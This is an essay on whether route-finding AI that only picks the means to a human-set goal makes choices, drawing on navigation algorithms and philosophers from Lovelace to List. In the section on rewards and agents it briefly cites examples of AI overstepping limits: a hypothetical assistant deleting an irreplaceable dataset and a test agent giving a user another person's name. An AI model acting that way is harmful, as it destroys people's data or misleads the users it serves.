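# Does an AI system that only picks the route to a human-set goal make choices?

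## How a route-finder works and what the claim about it says

A route-finder is a computer program that searches for the best path from a given start to a given goal. In satellite navigation, for example, a driver enters a destination, and the program compares routes on a road map and returns the best one, usually the fastest. Computer scientists call this kind of search optimisation, and they call the rule that scores the options the objective. The map can also represent a board game or a computer, with positions or states as its places and moves or commands as its roads. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) works this way, which is why people use navigation apps to explain what AI in general does.

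Some writers conclude that AI makes no choices, because humans fix the start and the destination and the machine only computes a path between them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture he gave as head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Etzioni (2017) said that self-driving cars "don't decide where to go" and remain tools. He added that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, could pick its next move but could not decide to play another game. Conn (2017) makes a similar distinction in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Most people let Google Maps pick the route to a new address, she writes, but they may well not want the car to pick the address.

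Other writers conclude that because an AI system makes no choices, it is neither good nor evil. In the newspaper column *Artificial intelligence is our slave*, Ilbury reasons that humans define the whole purpose of an AI system, so the question worth asking is whether humans are good. *Can automation be evil*, a Dalhousie University blog post, concludes that nothing a machine does could make it good or evil, even if everybody agreed that the act itself was evil.

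### The argument in premises

Step by step, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Humans set the goal that the system pursues.
2. The system finds only the means to that goal.
3. Choosing requires setting one's own goals.
4. So the system does not choose (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. What cannot choose its goals cannot be good or evil.
6. So the system is neither good nor evil (from 1, 2 and 5).

Premises 1 and 2 are about machines, and facts about how engineers build and use them can confirm or refute both. Premise 3 is about the concept of choice, and premise 5 is about the concepts of good and evil. Someone could read all of a navigation app's code and still wonder whether what it does counts as making a choice.

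A program that plans a trip to the airport will usually plan to reach the motorway first. Reaching the motorway is a sub-goal, an intermediate goal that a system adopts because it helps to reach the goal it was given. The driver never entered this sub-goal, so if premise 3 covered sub-goals, a route-finder would pass the test. Defenders of the claim must therefore use "goal" to mean only ends, or final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Popa gives a careful version of this view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She allows that an AI system might set goals of its own, but answers that these would be sub-goals serving a higher goal that designers had already set.

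In the online essay *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, dougsmith773158 traces premise 3 to Kant, for whom autonomy was the capacity to set one's own ends and to ask whether an aim is worth having. The essayist concludes that current models reason without choosing. This is choice in a thick sense, which requires judging which ends or standards are worth having as well as selecting. In a thin sense, to choose is to select one of several represented options because of how they compare. Etzioni himself used the thin sense when he described AlphaGo's autonomy as "choosing which move to make". If premise 3 is about thick choice, it is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion then doesn't rule out thin choice. If it is about thin choice, it needs a separate argument.

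Premise 1 also describes only what systems do now, whereas premise 5 concerns things that *cannot* choose their goals. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, Chai and Railton (2026) agree that for now humans mostly set the goals from outside, as a passenger sets a destination, but they add that nothing in the general idea of agency requires this. To reach step 6, a defender therefore has to show that a system given its goal from outside cannot revise it, which premise 1 alone does not show.

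Engineers have their own terms for the contrast. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) define "functional agency" by three conditions: the system generates actions toward some objective, it represents how actions lead to outcomes, and it adapts when that relation changes. By this definition, a thermostat lacks functional agency and a self-driving car has a fair degree of it. They describe functional agency as autonomy in means and distinguish it from the stronger condition of generating one's own ends. Plainer terms for the two are operational autonomy, the ability to pursue a given goal without step-by-step guidance, and goal autonomy, the ability to set or revise one's final goals.

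Someone could accept that a route-finder chooses and still deny that it can be good or evil. Popa similarly holds that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility, but she ascribes to them a kind of agency that is not moral agency.

### A map with five roads

Dijkstra's algorithm, which dates from 1959, is the standard textbook method for finding shortest paths. Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues (2025) set out its rule for students in *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses*. For every junction, the program records the length of the shortest route from the start that it has found so far. It takes the junction with the shortest recorded route among those not yet finalised, marks that route as final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours. Then it repeats. Finalising the nearest junction is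 safe as long as every road has a positive length, because any other route to it would have to pass through another junction that is at least as far from the start.

An example map has a start S, a goal G, and two junctions, A and B. Five one-way roads connect them: S to A takes 4 minutes, S to B takes 2, B to A takes 1, A to G takes 5, and B to G takes 8.

| Junction settled | Best cost to A | Best cost to B | Best cost to G |
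|---|---|---|---|
| S, at 0 | 4, from S | 2, from S | none yet |
| B, at 2 | 3, from B | 2 | 10, from B |
| A, at 3 | 3 | 2 | 8, from A |
| G, at 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, the program drops the direct road to A because 2 + 1 is less than 4. In the third row, it drops the road from B to G because 3 + 5 is less than 10. Once it has settled G, it stops and traces the route back from G to A to B to S. The fastest route is S-B-A-G, which takes 8 minutes. The other two, S-A-G and S-B-G, take 9 and 10 minutes.

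Now suppose that the road from B to A passes a school, and somebody at the navigation company adds a 3-minute penalty to it, so that it counts as 4 minutes. The program settles S and then B as before. Reaching A through B would now total 2 + 4 = 6, so the program keeps the direct road from S, at 4. It settles A and finds G at 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than the 10 it had found earlier. The best route is now S-A-G, at 9, while the old route would total 11.

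The start, destination and roads are the same, but the driver spends one more minute in the car because someone changed a number that represents a judgement about schoolchildren and drivers' time. A penalty of half a minute would not have changed the route, but any penalty above one minute does. Whoever sets the penalty is deciding how much delay a quieter school street is worth, and a company that leaves it at zero has decided this too. Setting the penalty therefore involves a value judgement, as does setting the start and destination.

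Humans fixed nearly everything in this example. They supplied the map of junctions and roads available to the program, the weights (including the penalty), the endpoints, and the search method. They also set the stopping rule, under which the search ends when it settles G and returns the route with the lowest total. The program computed the running totals, the order in which it settled the junctions, and the route. Nobody had written down "S-A-G" beforehand, though anyone following the same rule by hand would have found it.

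In a real app, the driver supplies the endpoints and perhaps a wish to avoid tolls, while designers supply the cost rule and decide what to assume about traffic. Bellenguez and colleagues show that the simple method can fail once a road's cost depends on the time of day. In their small example, it returns an arrival time of 11 when a detour would have reached the goal at 3. The method works again if designers assume that a car entering a road later never reaches the end sooner than one that entered earlier. Popa's main example has the same structure. Software that monitors a patient's mental health may overestimate the risk of self-harm whenever the data are unclear. That makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, so they treated underestimating the risk as the worse error.

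### Streets that the driver never mentioned

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google engineers raised the "perceived cost" of roughly 100 congested road segments in each of ten large US cities. Over six months, they switched the change on and off between days. Drivers' destinations stayed the same, and the change rerouted under 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the targeted segments, and by about 0.35% over all the segments that the change affected. These gains are small, and the figures are Google's own. Drivers who had not asked the app for a route also benefited.

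The effect on bystanders can also be bad. In *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, Lorente Martínez bases his case on rat-running, the practice of leaving a jammed main road for narrow residential streets. He draws on a 2015 experiment by Kojima, Elfferding and Kubota, who found that some navigation systems encourage the practice and argued that it exposes pedestrians to a higher risk of accidents. He explains that the program minimises one driver's time and treats all other traffic as a fixed condition, so it ignores the effect on people on the residential street. He proposes "hybrid" strategies, which would still look for a good route for the driver but would also take into account the burden that route puts on traffic in general. In his view, a side effect becomes a design choice rather than an accident when developers know of it and leave it in place.

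Bellenguez and colleagues list others whom the driver's request leaves out: residents who get the noise and fumes, schools, hospitals whose access roads fill up, and local authorities that pay for worn-out surfaces and lose their say over which streets should carry through traffic. Safe Routes Partnership's *Routes of Health* (2021) records similar complaints about side streets near parks and schools in the United States. A 2022 French law requires the platforms to offer greener routes.

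It is less certain how much apps push traffic into side streets overall. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated wider use of routing apps and found that vehicles left the freeway for shortcuts on roads with traffic lights and stop signs, which weren't designed for that much traffic. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated Florence, Milan and Rome and found that traffic gathered on big roads instead. As the share of drivers following an app rose from none to all, the share of emissions on motorways and major arterial roads rose from about 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. The findings differ partly because the 2017 simulation counts arterial roads among the shortcuts. Cornacchia and colleagues also asked the apps for routes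 under typical traffic, which leaves out accidents and other surprises, when side-street shortcuts look most attractive. Their result doesn't rule out that apps flood side streets, but it suggests that apps can also concentrate traffic on major roads, where the residents are third parties too.

They also found that different services return different routes for the same trip, with an average overlap of about 76%. One company, TomTom, offers fastest, shortest and "eco" settings, so the endpoints alone do not determine the route.

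A defender of the claim can accept all this. If designers set the costs, then humans decide even more than premise 1 covers, and Lorente Martínez places the responsibility on developers. But the evidence weakens the suggestion in premise 2 that finding "only the means" is a minor, technical task, because the means are what matter to someone who lives on the street in question.

### From written costs to rewards and instructions

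In the five-road example, somebody could open a file and read the penalty for passing the school, but many AI systems have no such file. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a rule that gives a number, the reward, for good results, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more frequent. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaGo played large numbers of games against itself, kept track of wins and losses, and so developed a policy for picking moves in positions that no engineer had scored. The navigation company could similarly give its program only a record of how long each finished trip took and leave it to work out a value for every road. If the reward depends only on minutes, passing the school carries no extra penalty, even though nobody entered a zero for it. Wright and Sparks (2023) conclude that no one can completely foresee what such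 a system will do in a given situation.

The distance grows again with an AI agent, which takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Today an agent is usually a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. Miehling and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which a human states the task in words, clarifies it when necessary and approves certain actions, and the agent works out the rest. Chai and Railton give the example of an agent that a user asks to buy a film ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, it might look up showtimes and reviews, take the user's past preferences into account, and pay. The user has named the goal but said hardly anything about which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a cinema on the far side of town or an expensive seat.

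Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed, pointed out that people leave such limits unstated all the time. An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they should not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it. Etzioni imagined an assistant that is told to reduce hard drive use and deletes its owner's only copy of a dataset that took years to assemble. Agents in tests have also taken unwelcome shortcuts. Miehling and colleagues describe one that could not find a colleague in a simulated workplace, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

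Something may act as a penalty even when nobody has stated one. Chai and Railton note that developers often add a further round of training, using a reward model meant to align the system with human preferences, and an agent that asks before it deletes a folder probably learned to do so through some kind of training. But no one can look up that penalty and change it from 3 to 1. The small map had only three routes, each with a known penalty, whereas an agent with a browser and a bank card can pursue its goal by nearly any means its tools allow. Premise 1 can stay true, since a human still names the goal, even as humans specify less and less of the system's conduct.

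### Three questions in one claim

People who say that AI only picks the route tend to answer three questions at once. The first is whether the system chooses at all, and the answer may differ between the thin sense and the thick sense. The second is whether it chooses its ends. The five-road program plainly does not, but the answer is less obvious for trained systems, and how far people set their own ends is also open to dispute. The third is whether the system is a moral agent, a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. Answering "no" to the second question settles neither of the others without premise 3 or premise 5.

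## Arguments that picking a route is not choosing

Anyone who holds premise 3, that choosing requires setting one's own goals, still has to explain what a person does in choosing that a route-finder doesn't. Writers have given several answers since the 1840s. Some imply that no machine could ever choose, while others rule out only programs that score all their options by a fixed rule, as the five-road program does.

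### Origination and will

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To prevent exaggerated ideas about its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a machine lacks origination, the ability to start something that its orders did not already contain.

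For Lovelace, it was enough that somebody knew which operations to carry out, even if nobody knew the results in advance. Astronomers' published values for some 295 numbers describing the moon's motion agreed exactly for only about a third of them, and she expected the engine to remove the errors that came from faulty calculation. She also described how the engine would follow one of two courses depending on an earlier result. So she could have accepted that nobody wrote down "S-A-G" beforehand and still denied that the five-road program originated it.

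But she left one task to people that now looks like a job for a machine. The steps of a calculation can usually be arranged in many ways, and she thought it essential to choose the arrangement that took the least time. That is an optimisation problem, much like finding the fastest route, and the software that translates programs for modern processors routinely solves versions of it. The things people "know how to order" a machine to do now include some of this arranging.

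A century later, Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed that she had no evidence that the engine could be original, but he noted that it was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that was. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught.

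Turing also disputed the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, reporting that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who make this claim assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number. A machine following orders can therefore be unpredictable, but this is weak evidence that it chooses, since dice are unpredictable too.

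Turing's remarks on learning are a better reply to Lovelace. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic permit many next steps, and he wrote that "these choices" separate a brilliant reasoner from a footling one. A teacher might supply some of the rules for making these choices, but the machine might produce others itself by generalising from experience. Turing saw that this sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes less ambitious ones, and he suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. Lovelace's point then holds for the basic rules, which people wrote, but nobody ordered the rules that the machine arrived at.

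Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, urged readers to reject the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it. He gave the working example of programs that learn to play games. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and play the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weighting of those factors best fits the games that were won, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that such a program could beat its programmer at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that the list of factors might be rigid, but thought the program showed originality in both its tactics and its weights.

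Wiener saw this as a reason to worry. If a bottle factory's program aims at maximum production, its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games may find a way to win on points that sacrifices everything the country cares about. In both cases people set the goal, as premise 1 requires. The danger is that the machine will pursue it by means they did not foresee and may not understand in time.

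Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His argument allows that machines can be capable, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* he later accepted that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people.

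Samuel's subsidiary intentions are sub-goals, and his argument is premises 1 and 2 plus the claim that machines lack a will. Unlike Lovelace's remark, it covers learning machines, because a programmer also wrote the rule by which the checkers program changed its weights. If the argument works, no machine that people build makes choices.

Samuel's argument is weak where it allows only two options, magic and illusion. Many philosophers accept a third, that the human will is real and also has causes. A driver may avoid the school street because her parents taught her to. Her intention then derives from theirs, yet she still chooses her route. Samuel could reply that she can reconsider what her parents taught her, whereas the program can't reconsider what he wrote. That may well be true of his program, but this reply depends on her ability to revise her aims, which is separate from the ability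 to originate them. Showing that a programmer gave a machine its first aims does not show that the machine can't revise them.

### Judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a different objection. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using fairly simple rules. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of his 1976 book, reports that he was astounded when people hailed the program as the beginning of automated psychotherapy. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he responded by distinguishing deciding, a computational activity that people can program, from choosing, which is the product of judgement. He held that judgement can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers.

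Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be "correct", but he argued that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom.

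The philosopher Moor gave the strongest reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), which separates two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just selecting something, as when someone takes a card during a magic trick. The broad sense also includes investigating and evaluating the options first. He argues that Samuel's checkers program decides in the broad sense because it looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions that could result, and selects a move on that basis. The scoring formula doesn't disqualify it, since a person could use the same formula, only more slowly. A lack of awareness doesn't disqualify it either, since people make many complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

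Moor then considers cases where it is hard to say which answer is correct, such as a professor's grades. He says we assess the decision-maker in such cases by the reasons given. His example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached its conclusions, and experts accepted 75% of its recommendations in a preliminary evaluation. Weizenbaum had objected that a computer is an outsider to human affairs. Moor answers that an outsider with the relevant information can be competent, as a foreign doctor may be, so we should find out how well a computer judges by testing it.

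This reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because Weizenbaum had already granted that computers might get some answers right. He objected to the basis on which they reach them. He therefore needs to explain what the right basis would be, and Angus, who was broadly sympathetic, complained that the book contains no such explanation. Angus also shows what one might look like. Apples and oranges can be added together once somebody has described both as pieces of fruit, but no rule of arithmetic can show that this is the right description. Somebody must first judge that the two are comparable for the purpose at hand.

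In the five-road example, a person made that judgement by deciding to express the risk to schoolchildren in minutes, and the program only added up the results. The argument from judgement therefore works well against a program with a fixed scoring rule. It applies less clearly to a system that learns from examples which things to treat as comparable. Weizenbaum would still have excluded such a system because he held that its intelligence must be alien to human concerns. But that is a separate objection from the one about calculation, and visitors from another planet might find human concerns baffling and still make choices about their own.

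In June 2024, Pope Francis drew the same line as Weizenbaum, but he reserved the word "decide" for people, where Weizenbaum had reserved "choose". The Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) gives the full text of his address to the leaders of the G7 countries. He told them that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". A decision in his sense demands practical evaluation, for which he used the Greek word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

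Despite their different vocabulary, both accept that a machine can select among options by some criterion, which is choice in the thin sense. Both think that people can also judge what a situation calls for when no formula settles it, and conclude that people must keep certain decisions for themselves. Francis's example is software that helps judges decide whether to let a prisoner serve a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, but he said that people develop and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. A prediction of 30% does allow for surprises, as a designer could point out, but only across a group of similar prisoners. The judge has to decide about one of them, including how much risk is acceptable for the sake of giving that person another chance, which no probability can settle.

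In January 2025, two Vatican departments developed the position in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that quotes the address. They write that AI can "make certain choices autonomously" and find solutions that its programmers did not foresee. Yet they hold that only the human being is truly a moral agent, and that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which is premise 1 almost word for word. They also warn that control over the systems may diminish as they learn more independently.

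The Vatican departments waver slightly on whether AI's limits are permanent. They write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for change, but elsewhere they say that it is confined to a logical and mathematical framework with inherent limitations, and that it lacks the body and personal history through which human intelligence develops. Francis similarly told the G7 that AI can examine only what people have put into numerical form. Lovelace wrote that many people wrongly suppose that because the engine prints numbers, its processes must be arithmetical, when it could handle its quantities as if they were letters or any other symbols. So the fact that machines work with numbers doesn't determine what those numbers can represent. If judgement requires a body and a personal history, no machine without them can judge, whatever its scoring rule. But that requirement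 needs an argument, and the Vatican departments' argument rests partly on a religious account of the person as a unity of body and soul.

Moor thought the only thing computers should never decide was what our basic goals and values should be. He did not say that they *could* never do so, and forbidding it would have little point if it were impossible.

### Ties, worthy desires and hard choices

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserve "choosing" for cases in which somebody takes one option because they prefer it to the others. Somebody who is indifferent between the options, but would rather have one of them than none, can only pick. For example, a shopper facing a shelf of identical soup tins picks one.

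The five-road program reaches a tie when the penalty for passing the school is one minute. The route S-B-A-G then totals 8 + 1 = 9, the same as S-A-G. The program returns S-A-G because it found the direct road to A first and replaces a route only when it finds a strictly shorter one. If the programmer had told it to replace routes in a tie as well, it would have returned S-B-A-G. Whether the car passes the school therefore depends on one symbol in the code, which the programmer probably chose without considering the school.

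By this definition, the program picks only when routes tie. With any other penalty, it selects a route because that route scores better, which has the structure of choosing. A critic can object that a score is not a preference and that the only preferences involved belong to the driver and the company. This objection is serious, but it concerns whose preferences they are, which the distinction between picking and choosing doesn't settle. People also pick when they are indifferent, so the distinction doesn't rule out any machine as a chooser.

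Charles Taylor (1977), in *What Is Human Agency?*, asks more of a chooser. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires, and distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In weak evaluation, people only weigh what they happen to want, as when someone who is both hungry and hot considers whether to have lunch before or after a swim. In strong evaluation, people judge the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, noble or base, brave or cowardly.

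Strong evaluation doesn't distinguish between two routes with the same total of minutes and penalties, unless the driver has different motives for taking each. It matters when speed conflicts with safety. Suppose a driver is late for dinner and tempted to take the school street. A weak evaluator would weigh the minute saved against the risk. A strong evaluator might see the impatience as selfish and conclude that it shouldn't count at all. The five-road program cannot represent that thought, because it adds the 3-minute penalty for the school to the total in the same way as a 3-minute traffic delay.

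A designer could delete the school street from the map at the start and end of the school day, so that the program would never use it then, however much time it would save. The program would then behave as the strong evaluator does, but only the designer would have judged anybody's impatience to be selfish. A more ambitious system might assess its own objectives and drop some of them as unworthy. Taylor's definition alone doesn't exclude such a system. He excludes it with a further claim, made in *The Concept of a Person*, that things matter to agents in their own right, whereas a machine has purposes only in relation to the people who make and use it. That claim is close to Samuel's and needs the same kind of defence. Taylor also grants that somebody who only weighs desires is already reflective in a minimal way, so his argument applies to thick choice but not to thin choice.

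Ruth Chang's work concerns cases in which weighing the options doesn't settle which to choose. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two comparable options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility beyond the usual three of better, worse and equal. Her test is to improve one option slightly. If a career in law and a career in music were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make law better. Many people who cannot rank the two careers would still be unable to rank them after the rise, so the careers were not equal.

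The same test works on the map. Suppose nobody has agreed how many minutes a quieter school street is worth. S-B-A-G takes 8 minutes and passes the school, while S-A-G takes 9 and avoids it. S-B-G can be ruled out because it also avoids the school but takes 10. A program that adds a penalty of exactly one minute for passing the school scores the first two routes equally, at 9. Now the council retimes a traffic light and saves 15 seconds between S and B. The program scores S-B-A-G at 8.75 and picks it, but a driver who was torn between speed and safety will probably be just as torn as before. A program that gives every route a single total can represent a tie, but not indecision that persists after one route gets slightly faster.

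Instead of one penalty, a designer could enter a range, from half a minute to 3 minutes, and have the program prefer a route only if it has the lower total throughout the range. S-B-A-G would then total between 8.5 and 11 minutes, against 9 for S-A-G, so the program would prefer neither. After the council's change, S-B-A-G would total between 8.25 and 10.75, and the program would still prefer neither. This program passes Chang's test, and could show the driver both routes and ask which to take. Whether it represents parity is open to dispute, because John Broome and others argue that such cases involve only vagueness about which option is better. In either case, the single fixed score caused the problem, and machines can work without one.

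Chang (2024) similarly argues in *Human in the Loop!* that AI systems should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. She thinks designers wrongly assume that one option must be better than the other or the two must be equal. When options are on a par, people can do more than pick, because they can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to take it. A driver may resolve to be someone who keeps away from school streets, which then gives her a reason to take S-A-G even when she is in a hurry.

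A program could imitate this by drawing one of the two routes at random, storing the result and following it every morning. That looks more like picking once and repeating it, which people also do when they fall into a habit. A closer imitation would let the stored result change how the program scored other trips, so that it began to avoid hospitals and playgrounds as well. Chang could reply that a commitment, unlike a lasting change in the scores, is an act of will. To exclude this program too, she would have to explain what the will adds to such a change. Samuel argued in 1960 that the will is the whole difference between people and machines, but he did not explain what it adds.

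## Accounts on which such a system does choose

Other writers start from the process of choosing and ask whether a machine can carry it out. They mostly defend choice in the thin sense. They accept that an ordinary program is deterministic, meaning its exact state at one moment fixes its state at the next, but deny that this stops it from choosing.

### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that a deterministic program can do something even when it certainly won't. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) separates the program's theory of the actions open to it, which doesn't settle which one it will take, from the deterministic mechanism that selects the action whose consequences seem best. On this account, the program can take any action the theory leaves open, even though the mechanism determines which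 one it will take, so the apparent contradiction isn't a real one.

In the five-road example, the map serves as the theory. It shows two roads out of S but does not determine which one the car will take. With the 3-minute penalty for passing the school, the program evaluates the route to A through B and rejects it in favour of the direct road. It can send the car past the school, but it won't. McCarthy held that young children and rather simple computer systems can represent "I can, but I won't" internally and act accordingly.

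McCarthy also distinguished having choices from being conscious of them, and he thought being conscious of them required more structure. The five-road program keeps no record of a road once it has rejected it, so it couldn't report that the school street had been an option. A program that stored its rejected routes and could answer questions about them would come closer to being conscious of its choices in his sense. He explained the human feeling of free will similarly, by saying that people can observe the stage at which they have identified their options.

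Gary Drescher, another AI researcher, distinguished two kinds of machine in his book *Good and Real* (2006). A situation-action machine follows a stored rule for what to do in each situation. A choice machine represents several possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and takes the one whose predicted result it values most. By this test, a thermostat doesn't choose, because it switches the heating on below a certain temperature without predicting what would happen if it didn't. The five-road program does choose, since it compares the totals of different routes.

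A machine that searches for a route and one that looks it up can behave alike for a long time. Somebody could run the five-road search in advance for every possible trip, store the answers in a table, and install only the table in the car. The car would still take S-B-A-G, but without comparing routes. If the council then closed the road from B to A, a car running the search with an updated map would switch to S-A-G, while the car with the table would still head for the closed road.

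For Drescher, the comparison of routes still matters under determinism because it is one of the causes of the action. If the routes' totals had been different, the car would have taken a different road. Weizenbaum would have called this deciding rather than choosing, but he accepted that computers do it.

### Agents as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require examining a machine's internal workings. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess program usually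 take the intentional stance, assuming, for example, that it wants to win and has noticed that their queen is undefended.

Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A thermostat barely qualifies, because attributing a belief about the temperature to it predicts very little beyond what a description of its switch would. Unlike Drescher's test, this one doesn't depend directly on what happens inside the system. The car with the stored table is as predictable from its destination as the car that searches, at least while the roads stay the same.

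This seems to make agency depend on the observer. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They would foresee every movement of a stockbroker placing an order to buy shares, but they could miss that he might have placed the same order with different words or a different telephone. What these physically different movements share is that they place the same order, and Dennett thought this pattern was real even though it is visible only from the intentional stance.

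### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, gives the fullest recent account that builds on Dennett. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) sets three conditions for free will. Intentional agency means the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Alternative possibilities means it has different courses of action open to it. Causal control means its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List treats the conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

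List uses "free will" for the ordinary capacity to make choices and control the resulting actions, and he takes his conditions for it from everyday and legal practice. A court distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and a signature given while sober from one given under compulsion, without asking whether anyone's actions violated the laws of nature.

For the first condition, List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or a ranking of outcomes. The five-road program's map could therefore count as a belief, and its destination and penalty as desires. Language models are harder to assess because they may give inconsistent answers to different users, and some critics think they only reproduce statistical patterns in text. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that a system trained only to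 predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. They consider this largely an empirical question. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of where places are and when events happened. This shows that the models have something like a map, but not that they act on it.

List answers the complaint that these systems are "just mechanisms" by pointing out that the same thing can be described at several levels. A computer is a physical object with electricity flowing through it, and it also runs software. Engineers need the software level to understand what it does, even though the physical description is equally correct. People are also made of cells that follow the laws of physics, and we still explain their votes by what they believe and want.

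### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

Determinism most threatens the second condition. If the program's exact state fixes its next step, it never seems to reach a point where it could do one thing or another. Almost 60% of professional philosophers in a survey that List cites think free will is compatible with determinism, but some of them reconcile the two by dropping the requirement of alternatives. List keeps the requirement and argues that what is possible depends on the level of description.

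Suppose a machine has four exact states, numbered 1 to 4. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4, so the exact state determines the next one. In a coarser description, states 1 and 2 both count as "waiting at the junction", state 3 as "turning left", and state 4 as "turning right". Under this description, a machine waiting at the junction may turn either way, because it could be in state 1 or state 2. The machine is therefore deterministic at the fine level but indeterministic at the coarse one. List argues that alternatives at the level of agency are the ones that matter for free will, because that is the level at which we explain choices.

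On its own, this argument proves little about choice, because a spinning coin may also land either way at the coarse level, and coins don't choose. List's account excludes coins because they have no goals and so fail the first condition.

A harder problem arises if the coarse description includes the system's goals. If it includes the roads, the destination and a 3-minute penalty, only S-A-G has the lowest total, so a program that always acts on its totals has only one route open. Two routes are open only when the penalty is 1 minute, because their totals then tie. People with firm preferences raise the same problem. List says that he always chooses a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants and that his friends can predict this, but that the choice is still his. He makes a similar point about Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church.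 In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

These examples rely on a second argument, about what it takes to explain an action by its purpose. Political scientists who explain a vote assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them, and picked one on that basis. If there were only one party, the voter's preference could not explain the vote. List concludes that if the best explanation of an AI system takes this form, we should also accept the alternatives it presupposes. So the second condition largely depends on the first.

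### Which cause makes the difference

List holds that a mental state causally controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and, with it, would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. His own intention to vote yes in a committee passes this test, because he would not have raised his arm without it and would still have raised it if the circumstances had been slightly different. The exact state of his brain is too specific to pass, since he could have had the same intention, and raised his arm, with slightly different brain activity.

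The five-road program does surprisingly well here. Reducing the school penalty from 3 minutes to half a minute changes its route from S-A-G to S-B-A-G. If the penalty stays at 3 minutes, the program still returns S-A-G when it runs on another computer or is rewritten in another programming language. The penalty therefore explains the route better than the electrical state of the chip does.

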